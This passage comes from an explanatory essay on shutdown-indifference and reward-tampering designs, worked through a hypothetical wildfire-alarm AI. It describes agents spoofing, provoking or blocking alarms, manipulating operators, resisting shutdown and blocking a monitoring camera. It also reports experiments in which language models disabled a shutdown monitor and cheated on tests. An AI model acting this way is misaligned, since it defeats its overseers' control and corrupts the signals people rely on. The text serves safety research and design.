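| 0 | 0.5 | No fire in sight | −0.50 | Leave it alone |
| −4 | 0.5 | No fire in sight | −0.46 | Leave it alone |
| −4 | 0.5 | Flames visible, no alarm yet | 3.50 | Suppress the alarm |

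The last two rows differ only in whether a fire has started, so the test has to include real fires. To study provoked alarms, the experimenters would set separate penalties for spoofing and provoking, then raise the penalty for spoofing above the one for provoking. An agent that responds to payoffs should then switch from releasing smoke to lighting fires.

To find out what caused an alarm, researchers replay the run from the same starting conditions without the suspect action. If the alarm disappears, the agent caused it, and the simulator's record shows whether the alarm was false or the agent had caused a real fire. If removing the action makes an alarm sound during a real fire, the agent had suppressed it. People who don't know the payoff settings should also read the transcripts, because automatic cheating detectors make mistakes. In the first experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence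 and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 22% of the submissions the detector flagged were not cheats.

The condition with no payoff gap is essential, because agents can raise false alarms for reasons unrelated to payoffs. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), a model with access to real weather alerts reported a hazard in 28 of 32 cases that had no alert, even though nothing in the set-up rewarded a false alarm. Adding one sentence about how to handle such cases cut the number to 10.

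The experimenters should also vary the chance that tampering works. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a game in which eight agents chose whether to collude under 20 combinations of payoffs and difficulty. The perceived chance of success affected their choices far more than the size of the reward. An experiment that varied only the payoff gap could therefore find little effect because tampering seemed unlikely to work.

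The main experiment would take 3,150 runs, with 210 for each combination of five payoff gaps and three tampering costs. That is a little under twice as many as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used. The results would be evidence that the payoff gap causes tampering if false or provoked alarms rose when the gap was positive, suppression rose when it was negative, and both fell as tampering cost more. If false alarms were just as common with no gap, the gap could not explain them. A model that tampered in 5% of the runs where it would gain might be responding to the gap, but it would tamper far less reliably than the agent in Thornley's First Theorem.

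## Making the system indifferent to its own trigger

If the payoff gap creates the incentive to tamper, a designer can try to close the gap by adding a constant to the response payoff, but this works only until the gap changes. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent to its shutdown button and then wins the lottery. Continuing to operate is now worth more, so the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. The wildfire system's gap would change whenever a drone broke down or the forecast turned dry.

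*Utility indifference*, which Arbital traces to a technical report by Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the constant for every action the agent might take. Let a be what the system does before the alarm, and p(a) the chance that the trigger then fires. Let Q(a) be the expected payoff if it stays quiet and R(a) the expected payoff if it fires. The designer adds this amount to every payoff in the response branch:

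f(a) = Q(a) − R(a).

The first term compensates the system for what it would have earned on a quiet day. The second takes away what it expects to earn from the response. The expected payoff in each branch is then

quiet branch: Q(a)

response branch: R(a) + Q(a) − R(a) = Q(a).

Weighting the branches by their probabilities gives

(1 − p(a)) × Q(a) + p(a) × Q(a) = Q(a).

The chance of an alarm has dropped out. This is the proof of Theorem 4 in Soares and colleagues' paper, which concludes that the agent always prefers the action with the higher quiet payoff and will not give up any of that payoff to change the probability of a button press. The adjustment also preserves the agent's ranking of the ways to fight a given fire, because it adds the same amount to the value of each.

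### The wildfire system with the adjustment

With the earlier payoffs, a real fire is worth 6 on average, a false alarm 10 and a quiet period 0. The adjustment compares the two branches, so both must remain possible whichever act the system chooses. Suppose each kind of tampering works 90% of the time.

| Act | Quiet payoff | Response payoff | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
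| Block the inlet | −0.03 | 5.97 | −6 | −0.03 |
| Spoof with smoke | −1 | 8.96 | −9.96 | −1 |
| Provoke a fire | −3 | 3 | −6 | −3 |

Waiting is now the best plan. The scale of the response objective also no longer matters, because adding 100 to every response payoff raises R by 100 and lowers the adjustment by 100.

But the system avoids tampering here only because tampering lowers its score on quiet days. If the owners score every quiet period as 0, whatever the system did during it, all four totals are 0 and the system has no reason either to tamper or to avoid tampering.

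Penalizing the system after an alarm would not deter it from causing one. Suppose the owners deduct 100 points whenever investigators find that the system caused an alarm. The deduction lowers R, but the adjustment rises by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. To have any effect, a deduction must also apply when no alarm follows. For example, the owners could deduct points for every smoke canister that leaves the store.

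Soares and colleagues distrust penalties for manipulation because an agent that wants to manipulate will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The objection is weaker when the penalty only has to break a tie, since the system then has no incentive to manipulate.

### A system that never expects an alarm

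Until somebody presses the button, an agent with this adjustment behaves exactly like an agent that has only its ordinary objective and believes nobody will ever press the button (Theorem 5 of the same paper). It therefore doesn't prepare for the button to be pressed.

Suppose that the wildfire system maps the forest on quiet days. Checking the drones' pumps uses up mapping time worth 0.01 and raises the share of fires they contain from 30% to 60%, so a real fire is worth 6 instead of 3. With a fire in 1% of periods, the check gains 0.03 on average, three times the value of the lost mapping time, and a system without the adjustment would carry it out. With the adjustment, a larger deduction cancels the gain from the better response, leaving only the loss of 0.01, so the system skips the check. By Theorem 6, this holds however small the loss from preparing and however large the loss from failing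 to prepare.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that writes the control software for machinery on a building site. The agent would accept no inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, even if its shutdown objective heavily penalized runaway machines. Holtman's adjusted car-factory agent was indifferent between a stoppable and an unstoppable production line at the same price. By Theorem 6, it would choose the unstoppable line if that line were a penny cheaper.

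Between emergencies, an emergency responder's job is mostly preparation. The adjusted wildfire system would neglect this, so it would respond to an alarm as hard as it could, but with flat batteries and untested pumps. It would also leave a cracked sensor unrepaired, because the crack affects only the chance of an alarm, and the adjustment makes the system indifferent to that chance.

Arbital attributes the problem to the minus sign in front of the response payoff. Anything that damages the response also raises the adjustment, so the damage appears to cause no loss. An agent could instead keep using the adjustment it calculated today, but it would then disapprove of its own later decisions, which would use a different adjustment. According to Arbital, an agent that can modify itself and plans for the recalculated adjustments will not keep its shutdown function.

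### Tying the button to bad luck

Theorem 4 also implies that an agent can raise Q(a) by choosing which outcomes go into it, because Q(a) is an average over the outcomes in which nobody presses the button.

In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average score without a press is 10. The adjustment gives the agent that same average when the arm presses the button, so its expected score rises from 5 to 10 even though the coin is still fair.

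By the same reasoning, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed heads. It might also take extreme gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed after every result except the best one.

The same argument applies to a detector. Suppose a day's mapping scores 10 in clear weather and 0 in fog, and half of all days are foggy. The system fits a smoke canister with a valve that opens in fog. Nearly all the days that stay quiet are now clear, so its expected score rises from about 5 to about 10. The system would gain from fitting the valve even if doing so used up mapping time worth 4. It has to fit the valve before it knows the weather, because once fog has come, a quiet day is worth 0 with or without smoke. The drones would then launch on half of all days, even though the design was meant to remove the system's interest in alarms.

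If every quiet day scored the same, the system would gain nothing by raising a false alarm to escape a bad one, but it would also have no reason to avoid tampering with its detector. Scoring quiet days by their results gives it a reason to avoid tampering that worsens those results, but also a reason to raise false alarms on bad days.

### Fixing the probability in advance

Arbital also describes a simpler scheme, in which the agent acts as though the chance of a press were fixed, at 25% for example:

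score = 0.75 × (expected payoff if nobody presses) + 0.25 × (expected payoff if somebody does).

No action can change the weights, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. Because the response always counts for a quarter of the score, the agent also has a reason to prepare for it.

The agent can still choose which events the button press is correlated with. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Its scoring gives a press a 25% chance, so it then treats the asteroid as having a 25% chance of hitting. The agent could likewise buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if it loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

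Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the true probability of a press and looking for an action that remains best after accounting for its effect on that probability. Sometimes no such action exists. Suppose a press is initially 10% likely. Committing to press when the asteroid hits then seems to cut the danger to 10%. But that commitment makes a press 99% likely, and at 99% the opposite commitment looks better, so the agent never settles on either one.

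Their actual proposal uses *causal conditioning*. The agent evaluates its plan as if something outside the world had set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed" and left everything else alone. The asteroid then has a 99% chance of hitting in both cases, so the agent sees no benefit in linking the button to it. Arbital's article suggests that such an agent might still misbehave, because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world and could end up treating the actual world as almost impossible.

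That may be tolerable for a shutdown button, since shutting down is much the same task whatever caused the button to be pressed. But an alarm is useful only because it correlates with fires. If something outside the world sets the alarm to "on", the forest is still in its usual state, which means it isn't burning in 99% of periods.

### Obedient systems that spoil the signal

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare these schemes in one causal model. An agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to obey. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. First, it shuts down whenever the person asks. Second, it ensures that the person is vigilant, which means asking whenever shutting down would be better than continuing. Third, shutting it down does no harm on average, which rules out an agent that makes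 itself indispensable.

Utility indifference removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on the person's request, in the sense used in the earlier diagrams. Carey and Everitt show that this is not enough to ensure obedience. They can prove only a weaker property, that the agent obeys the requests it actually receives, and only if it remains able to obey regardless of its earlier actions. Theorem 6 gives no reason to expect that this condition will hold.

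Causal conditioning, also called *causal indifference*, does better. The agent scores each plan partly by how well it would do if the request had come, so it avoids building sub-agents that won't stop. The proof requires only that some obedient plan exists. But both proofs assume that an agent with no incentive to influence the person will leave the person vigilant.

That assumption can fail. In one of their examples, manipulating the operator happens to raise the agent's ordinary reward, so the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever the operator says. The manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they would want it, and on average they end up worse off than if the agent had shut down. Both utility indifference and causal indifference lead to this result.

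The wildfire equivalent of a vigilant person is a sensor that catches every fire. Suppose the shortest mapping route passes the mast, and the drones' rotors blow clean air across the sensor's inlet. The system takes that route because it is short, and so suppresses alarms even though it has no incentive to.

Causal indifference has a further weakness with detectors that doesn't arise with a shutdown button. The system gains nothing by setting off the alarm, but it can still gain by lighting a fire, because the fire affects the payoff directly. Suppose the owners have corrected the scoring so that a false alarm earns 0. In the imagined world where the alarm is on, a fire is burning in only 1% of periods, so waiting earns an average of 0.06. Lighting a fire there earns 6, minus the points lost by lighting it. Carey and Everitt's version adds the scores from the two imagined worlds with equal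 weight, so that loss is counted twice, and arson is worthwhile if the loss is less than 2.97.

A smaller weight on the alarm world would reduce this incentive. At a weight of 1%, the true frequency of fires, the system gains from arson only if arson costs less than about 0.06. But the pump check is then worth only 0.0003, so the system skips it. At equal weights, the check is worth 0.03, which exceeds its doubled cost of 0.02, so the system carries it out. In this example, a weight large enough to make the system prepare also gives it a substantial incentive to light fires.

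### Incomplete preferences

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes building a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved design problem and presents Thornley's proposal as an alternative. Thornley drops the assumption that preferences are complete. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time. It would have a *preferential gap* between outcomes with different shutdown times, which differs from indifference because slightly improving one outcome doesn't make the agent prefer it. Similarly, a person may be unable to choose between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown, and a slightly higher salary for the accountant may not change that. A designer therefore doesn't have to balance the two branches exactly.

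A second rule covers uncertain outcomes. The agent prefers one option to another if the first is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose leaving the button alone earns 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, and blocking it earns 0 and 2. If blocking cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 90% to 10%, blocking has the higher expected payoff, 1.8 against 1.2. But leaving the button alone is better at either time, so Thornley's agent leaves it alone.

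Applying the rule to the wildfire system means replacing the time of shutdown with the time of the alarm, counting "never" as a possible time. At the original payoffs, provoking a fire then loses 3 whether or not an alarm comes, so the system won't do it. It won't block the inlet either, for the same reason. But the rule doesn't rank spoofing against waiting, because spoofing loses 1 on a quiet day but earns 8.96 given an alarm, compared with 6 for waiting. Thornley suggests that the agent could then pick whichever remaining option has the highest expected payoff, which here is spoofing, at 7.97 against 0.06 for waiting. If the owners score false alarms as 0, spoofing is worse than waiting whether or not an alarm comes, so the rule excludes it.

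The coin example is a problem here too. Suppose the agent scores the same with and without the arm when someone has pressed the button. When nobody has, it scores 10 with the arm and 5 without it, so an agent following the rule as stated would build the arm.

The proposal does allow preparation. The pump check is slightly worse on a quiet day and much better in a fire, so the rule lets the system decide by expected payoff, which favours the check. But if repairing a sensor takes time and changes only whether an alarm comes, the rule that stops the system from using resources to block a sensor also stops it from using them to fix one.

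Another difficulty arises when the system can tamper without giving anything up. Thornley would train the preferential gap by running an agent repeatedly through the same situation with its memory erased, and lowering its reward each time it repeats a shutdown time. The best policy is then to choose at random, which is harmless in a test with a shutdown button. But if a wildfire system could affect its alarm without a sacrifice during a real fire, it might leave the outcome to chance.

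Thornley also accepts that such agents will be reckless, taking a slightly better payoff now even if it makes an early shutdown almost certain. The wildfire system would charge batteries in dry grass to save a minute, however likely a fire became, and so would a system with utility indifference. Thorstad argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Whether that loss is justified depends on how strongly systems would otherwise resist shutdown, and he finds limited evidence that they would.

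### Scoring the system as if it could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* instead proposes letting the agent refuse shutdown without penalty, so that it has no reason to prevent shutdown in ways that carry one. The agent then receives the same reward as if it had refused, whether or not it did, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

Suppose that in the paper's small grid, going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses shutdown, and a detour to press the button that disables shutdown is worth 9. Under the new goal, each route earns the same amount even if the agent accepts shutdown, and accepting adds 1. The best choice is to go straight and accept, for 11. The agent receives its reward when it chooses, so a later shutdown can't reduce it. The bonus also gives the agent no reason to cause a shutdown, because it earns the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not a request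 comes.

The paper proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, with no loss of performance before the first request. The proof assumes that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. According to a footnote, however, the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from preventing requests when it loses nothing by doing so.

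In the paper's first grid experiment, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs in the two settings where a request could arrive through the approved channel. Requests came only 90% of the time, so the agents accepted nearly every request. No other training method exceeded 10%.

One test gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it detected the cheating. When instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, though they still cheated in about 92% of cases. This large drop shows that models follow a goal described in a prompt, but not that training would give them that goal.

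To apply this to the wildfire system, the designer would treat the alarm as a request to stop mapping and start firefighting. The system would choose its quiet-day actions as though it could ignore the alarm and go on mapping. Faking, provoking or blocking an alarm would then take effort and gain the system nothing, unless the alarm also helped the mapping, for example by clearing people out of the forest. The system would also gain nothing from the valve that opens in fog, because it would choose as though it still had to map in the fog after the alarm, and so would expect 5 with or without the valve.

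A system that plans as though it will always be mapping has no reason to keep its pumps or sensor working. The paper's extension for sub-agents penalises a known set of actions that create agents unwilling to accept changes. A designer could similarly penalise neglect of equipment, but only the kinds someone had thought to list. The design also requires that the system be able to refuse the alarm, at least during training, and few owners would want it to have that option during a fire.

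### Who looks after the equipment

The table applies the four tests to the wildfire system, assuming that tampering costs it something and that false alarms score 0.

| Design | Avoids causing alarms | Avoids preventing alarms | Maintains the sensor | Prepares the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, except on bad quiet days | Yes, except on good quiet days | No | No |
| Causal indifference | Fakes none, but may light fires | Yes, except as a side effect | No | Yes, if the alarm world has enough weight |
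| Incomplete preferences | Not if it can tie alarms to bad quiet days | Not if it can stop alarms on good quiet days | No | Yes, with a suitable second rule |
| Corrigibility Transformation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the four gives the system a reason to maintain its own sensor, because any such reason would also make it care whether alarms come. The owners could assign maintenance to a technician or put it on a fixed schedule. They could also award the system points on quiet days for charged batteries and a sensor that passes inspection.

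Direct scoring works fairly well with the Corrigibility Transformation, because that system uses its quiet-day score without adjustment. It works badly with utility indifference, because a failed inspection would be one more kind of bad quiet day, and the system could raise its expected score by causing a false alarm whenever the batteries were flat.

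## Choosing a trigger the system cannot profit from changing

Compensating payoffs are meant to make the system indifferent to the trigger without changing the trigger itself. A designer can instead change what the payoff depends on, so that the system gains nothing by altering the alarm. The payoff could depend on whether there is a real fire, whether the system believes there is one, what the sensor would have read if the system had followed a harmless routine, or how an overseer judges each action. All four ideas come from research on reward, not emergency alarms, so applying them to forest fires goes beyond the published results.

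### Scoring real fires

Suppose the owners award the 10 points only when the drones contain a real fire, whatever the sensor reports. A false alarm then earns nothing, so the system can't profit from using a smoke canister. The alarm still affects the payoff, but only by sending drones to a real fire.

The owners could also score losses, deducting 10 points for each fire the drones fail to contain and awarding nothing otherwise. The table compares the two scores using the earlier figures: fires occur in 1% of periods, the drones contain 60% of the fires the sensor detects, and spoofing subtracts 1 point, provoking subtracts 3, and blocking the inlet subtracts 0.03.

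| Plan for one period | Points for fires contained | Deductions for fires not contained |
|---|---|---|
| Wait honestly | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Spoof an alarm | −0.94 | −1.04 |
| Provoke a fire | 3.00 | −7.00 |
| Block the inlet | −0.03 | −0.13 |

If the owners award points for rescues, provoking a fire is by far the best plan. The score is accurate, since a fire did burn and the drones probably put it out. If the owners instead deduct points for losses, waiting honestly scores better than any kind of tampering. Blocking the sensor gained the system 0.01 when only fires that set off the alarm counted. Under this rule it loses the system 0.09, because an undetected fire keeps burning and the system loses points for the damage.

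Scoring losses gives the system a reason to act even when there is no fire, although it looks like the better choice. The system might drive campers away, or burn off undergrowth in spring, to prevent a fire in August, even though its owners wanted it to do very little between alarms. A later change to the score could also undo the protection against provoking fires. If the owners added a bonus of 12 for each fire contained, to encourage a vigorous response, provoking a fire would score 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 0.2, compared with about 0.03 for waiting.

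The system can still gain slightly from corrupting the trigger rule under either score if the sensor is imperfect. Suppose the sensor misses one fire in ten and a threshold of 15 would catch them all. With points for rescues, lowering the threshold earns the system another 0.01 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.006 per period, and it loses nothing when dust triggers a launch. The owners could remove this gain by deducting points for needless launches. If dust sets off the alarm in one period out of five, any deduction above 0.03 per launch is enough.

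### Learning about something the system can also cause

Nobody can tie a score directly to whether there was a fire. Someone has to infer that, and the system itself may be best placed to do so. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe a similar approach called *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximise the reward its user intends, and treats what the user tells it as evidence about that reward. In their rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. It would disregard a source it knew to be unreliable.

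Such an agent can't tamper with the intended reward, because nothing it does affects what the user intended. It can affect only the evidence. Everitt and colleagues argue that its only reason to do so is to make the evidence more informative. They assume that the evidence doesn't directly affect the outside world, that the user's intention doesn't directly affect what happens next, and that the reward doesn't depend on the evidence itself.

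Unlike an intention, a fire is something the system can cause. Its actions can therefore affect the condition it is supposed to be learning about, so the argument that protects the intended reward doesn't protect the forest. An alarm also breaks the first assumption, because it triggers drone launches and campsite evacuations.

Even trying to get better evidence can lead a system to do harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. Similarly, the wildfire system might light small fires to see how its sensor responds.

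Inference also needs a rule for how strongly the evidence supports each possibility. Suppose the sensor passes 150 in every fire and in one quiet period out of 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real fire is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

If the system has just opened a smoke canister, the reading would be high whether or not there is a fire, so the chance of a fire is still 1%. A designer who forgot about canisters would credit the system with a 91% chance of a fire worth 6 points, or about 5.5 points. A system that learned by trial and error would then find that opening a canister earns about 4.5 points after the deduction of 1.

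In direct learning, nobody observes the intended reward, so the agent can't learn this rule from its data and the designer has to supply it. Everitt and colleagues say the inference is highly sensitive to the designer's choice. The problem is milder for fires, which leave burnt trees that people can inspect later. But a wrong rule can also make a system treat a working sensor as faulty and ignore a real fire, even if it has no motive to suppress the alarm.

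### Scoring what the system believes

Ring and Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent overwrite what it observes. They argued that an agent maximising an observed reward would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward. In response, Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate its utility from that model instead of directly from its observations.

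In the second of his two examples, the agent observes a true-or-false variable that may change on every fourth step. The agent scores 1 when its action matches the variable's next value. It can predict three steps out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. The agent could overwrite its observations, but it would then lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

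Hibbard says that he demonstrates the idea by examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The agent in his examples keeps observing because it needs the information. In a fully predictable environment, it would place no extra value on further observations once it had an accurate model. Its actions also never affect the environment, so it couldn't do anything corresponding to arson.

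For the wildfire system, the rule would reward a rescue only if the system believes that it put out a real fire. This removes the reward for using a smoke canister but not for arson, because a system that starts a fire is right to believe that the fire is real. Provoking a fire therefore still earns 6 − 3 = 3. Lowering the threshold earns nothing, because the system knows that the air hasn't changed.

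The designer must also specify what the belief should be about. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state of the world. But some utility functions reward self-deception. An agent that values the reward signal itself assigns maximum utility to a world in which a device holds the signal at its maximum, and it can correctly believe that it lives in that world. Hibbard told them that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, so their result may not describe his proposal exactly. The distinction is still useful for an alarm, because a system that scores points for believing "the alarm is on" can make that belief true by spoofing its sensor.

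### Reading the beliefs correctly

A belief inside an AI system is a set of numbers, and a program must identify which of them represent "fire". Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). If the first possibility is "no fire" and the program still reads the numbers the old way, it will report 90% confidence that there is a fire when the system has only 10%.

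A system can also gain by entering a state that the program mistakes for the right one. Suppose the owners train the program on days with fires, when the system is also always planning drone routes. The program might learn to recognise the planning. The system could then earn points on a day without fires by planning routes, without changing the sensor, the threshold or the forest.

Everitt and colleagues find some protection against this in the ignoring agent, which plans as though its current objective will never change. If it also plans as though it will keep using its current model of the world, it has no reason to alter that model. The meaning of the model's numbers then stays stable enough for people to work out, at least in principle. This holds only if the model affects the outside world solely through the agent's actions and the reward function stays fixed. A foreseeing agent, which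 expects its objective or model to change, may try to preserve its current model and so resist retraining.

The system must also have some reason to keep track of fires. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent's view starts out accurate, and the agent can remove fake diamonds later. A model trained to predict what it will see therefore needs to represent where the real diamonds are. A system whose observations never revealed a fire would not need to track fires.

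Belief-based scoring can even create a motive for suppression. Suppose the owners deduct points for an uncontained fire only if the system believes that a fire is more likely than not. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −0.04. If the system blocks its inlet, it never reaches that level of belief, so it loses only the 0.03 that blocking subtracts and does better than by waiting. The owners can prevent this by weighting the deduction by probability. A blinded system still assigns a 1% chance to a fire burning out of control, so it loses 0.01 × 10 + 0.03 = 0.13 and has a reason to keep its sensor clear.

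### Asking what the sensor would have read

A *counterfactual trigger* depends on the reading the sensor would have given if the system had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues, drawing on work by Stuart Armstrong and others, describe this design for reward functions. The agent maximises the reward function its user would have set under the harmless policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent following that policy would walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

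The harmless policy for the wildfire system might keep the drones in their shed and leave every setting alone. The trigger then fires if the reading under that policy would have reached 150. Nothing the system does can change whether the trigger fires, so the change in probability in the original formula, p′ − p, is zero. The gain from tampering is therefore −c, the loss from the effort.

Suppose that on a dry afternoon the system lands a drone with an overheating battery in the grass, the grass catches fire, and the sensor reads 400. If the drone had stayed in its shed, the sensor would have read 20, so the counterfactual trigger doesn't activate and the system earns nothing for putting the fire out. Its expected payoff from provoking a fire falls from 3 to 0.01 × 6 − 3 = −2.94, because a fire would have started anyway in only 1% of periods. Waiting still earns 0.06.

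Spoofing and corrupting both fail because under the harmless policy the system opens no canister and keeps the threshold at 150. Suppressing also fails if the designer can tell, even when the real sensor is blocked, that a fire would have set off the alarm. Unlike utility indifference, this design lets the system benefit from a better response, so the system still has a reason to test its pumps.

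This trigger fails when the drone lands in the grass by accident and starts a fire. The fire is just as dangerous, but it would not have started under the harmless policy, so the trigger stays off and the system has no duty to respond. If, in every 1,000 periods, its drones accidentally start one fire and ten others start without them, the system will leave one fire in eleven to burn. Everitt and colleagues note a corresponding weakness in their own setting, where an agent may ignore a correction that its user would not have made under the harmless policy.

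The owners could restore the system's duty to fight fires it causes without making it profitable to start them. They might deduct 10 points for every fire the system causes and give back 5 if the drones contain it. Once such a fire is burning, responding gains the system 0.6 × 5 = 3 points on average. Starting one still loses an average of 7 points, before counting the effort. Starting a fire loses points with any refund smaller than the deduction. Alternatively, a fixed firefighting procedure that earns no points could respond to every alarm.

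### Estimating a reading that never happened

The deduction, the refund and the trigger all require the owners to know which fires the system caused. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual if the real and imagined worlds share stable mechanisms that it can learn. The designer then doesn't have to supply a rule for interpreting evidence, as direct learning requires, although the estimate can take a lot of computation.

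The owners could learn those mechanisms by grounding the drones on randomly chosen days and comparing how often fires start. Suppose that fires start on 1% of grounded days and 2% of other days. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a conventional statistical test, the owners would need about 2,300 days of each kind. Collecting that much data would take more than 12 years with one mast, but less than seven weeks with a hundred similar masts. The comparison would show that the drones double the number of fires, but not which fires they caused. To judge whether the drones caused a single fire, the owners would need a model that used the weather, lightning records and the drones' movements.

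Its training data matter. In the earlier social media example, the designers similarly scored the post-choosing algorithm on clicks predicted by a separate model. Everitt and colleagues warn that this model must predict what the original user would click, excluding any effect of earlier posts, and they suggest training it on posts offered individually. For the forest, this means using data from days when the drones were grounded. A model trained on days when they were charging in dry grass would count the extra fires as normal and partly reward the system for them.

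The system can also tamper with the estimate. If the model relies on a second mast in the next valley, where no drones are meant to fly, the system gains as much by placing a canister beside that mast as it once did by placing one beside the original sensor. If the model relies on flight logs, the system gains by deleting a flight.

The designer must also decide when the imagined harmless policy begins. If it begins on the day of installation, the imagined forest soon stops resembling the real one. The drones there never leave their shed, so the first fire burns the whole hillside and leaves nothing to set off an alarm the following summer. A new fire in the real forest, where the drones saved the trees, would then get no response.

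Restarting the comparison every midnight avoids that problem but leaves out whatever the system did the day before. If the system leaves a battery smouldering at 11 p.m. and the grass catches fire at 1 a.m., the fire would also have started if a harmless policy had taken over at midnight, so the trigger activates and the system gets its 6 points. A longer comparison detects slower tampering, but the forest in the comparison diverges further from the real one.

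### Rewarding one step at a time

The designs so far try to limit how much reward the system can gain from the alarm. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") removes later rewards from the calculation altogether. The agent maximises the immediate reward for an action plus an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action is, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can therefore work towards distant goals, but only by steps that make sense to the overseer.

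Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent acts, it has a control incentive on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on the later states and rewards too. The result for MONA follows from the path criterion, because no arrow leads from a later state or reward to anything in the MONA agent's score.

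An alarm tomorrow would add nothing to the wildfire system's reward for what it does today. The system would be rewarded for lowering a threshold, leaving an ember or scheduling a misleading recalibration only if the overseer approved of it. The overseer can also reward chores such as repairing sensors and charging batteries, which none of the designs for an indifferent system rewarded.

### The camera experiment

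In the camera grid described earlier, agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera, but an agent that looked only one step ahead did not. The grid is four squares by four, with a hole in the bottom left corner, and the camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the deductions of 0.01 per step total no more than 0.5. An agent that pushes one box into the hole, as intended, ends with less than 1 point, while an agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and end with at least 1.5, even if it uses every step.

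Farquhar and colleagues kept a second score that the agent never saw. It awarded 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 for the next, so blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes scored zero or less. They simulated an overseer by calculating how well the best policy under this hidden score would do from each position. They added random noise to represent poor judgement, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 to 50.

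With a noisier overseer, an agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without tampering. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the overseer's approval entirely, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all, but it tampered less than an agent with a very noisy overseer.

They repeated the experiment with neural networks trained by a standard algorithm. On average over ten runs of each method, MONA led to the intended behaviour and ordinary training led to blocking the camera. They also started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned this in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changed which behaviour was rewarded most, since a method that only kept agents from discovering the trick could not have removed it from a network that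 had already learned it.

In a final variation, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without tampering. A designer who knew the length of the shortest tampering plan could set the horizon just below it, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers won't know that length in practice.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about emergencies is its simulated overseer. The overseer's judgements came from a policy that already solved the task properly, and a fire service has no such policy to consult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training of this kind as a notable exception among methods that mostly haven't been tested in leading AI systems. But the experiments with language models had only two steps per run, and the camera experiment used no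 language model.

### Tampering within a step, and mistaken approval

Shortening the horizon does not deter tampering that is rewarded immediately. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which builds on the camera experiment, says that an agent with a short horizon can still find such a strategy by chance. In the wildfire example, the system opens the canister and receives the points within a single period. If one period counts as one step, MONA does not reduce the 8.9-point gain from spoofing.

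If each step lasted a minute, opening the canister and receiving the points hours later would fall in different steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too small for the system to do unacceptable damage. A drone can set fire to dry grass in a few seconds, so the second requirement may be hard to meet in a forest.

Short-sighted agents may also tamper by accident. If charging a battery in dry grass saves time now, the system will do it, and the resulting fire will earn it points it didn't plan for. Farquhar and colleagues admit they can't prove that a shorter horizon always means less long-term scheming, and they give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. They consider accidental tampering much less dangerous than deliberate planning.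 They are probably right about elaborate schemes, but a single careless landing can start a fire.

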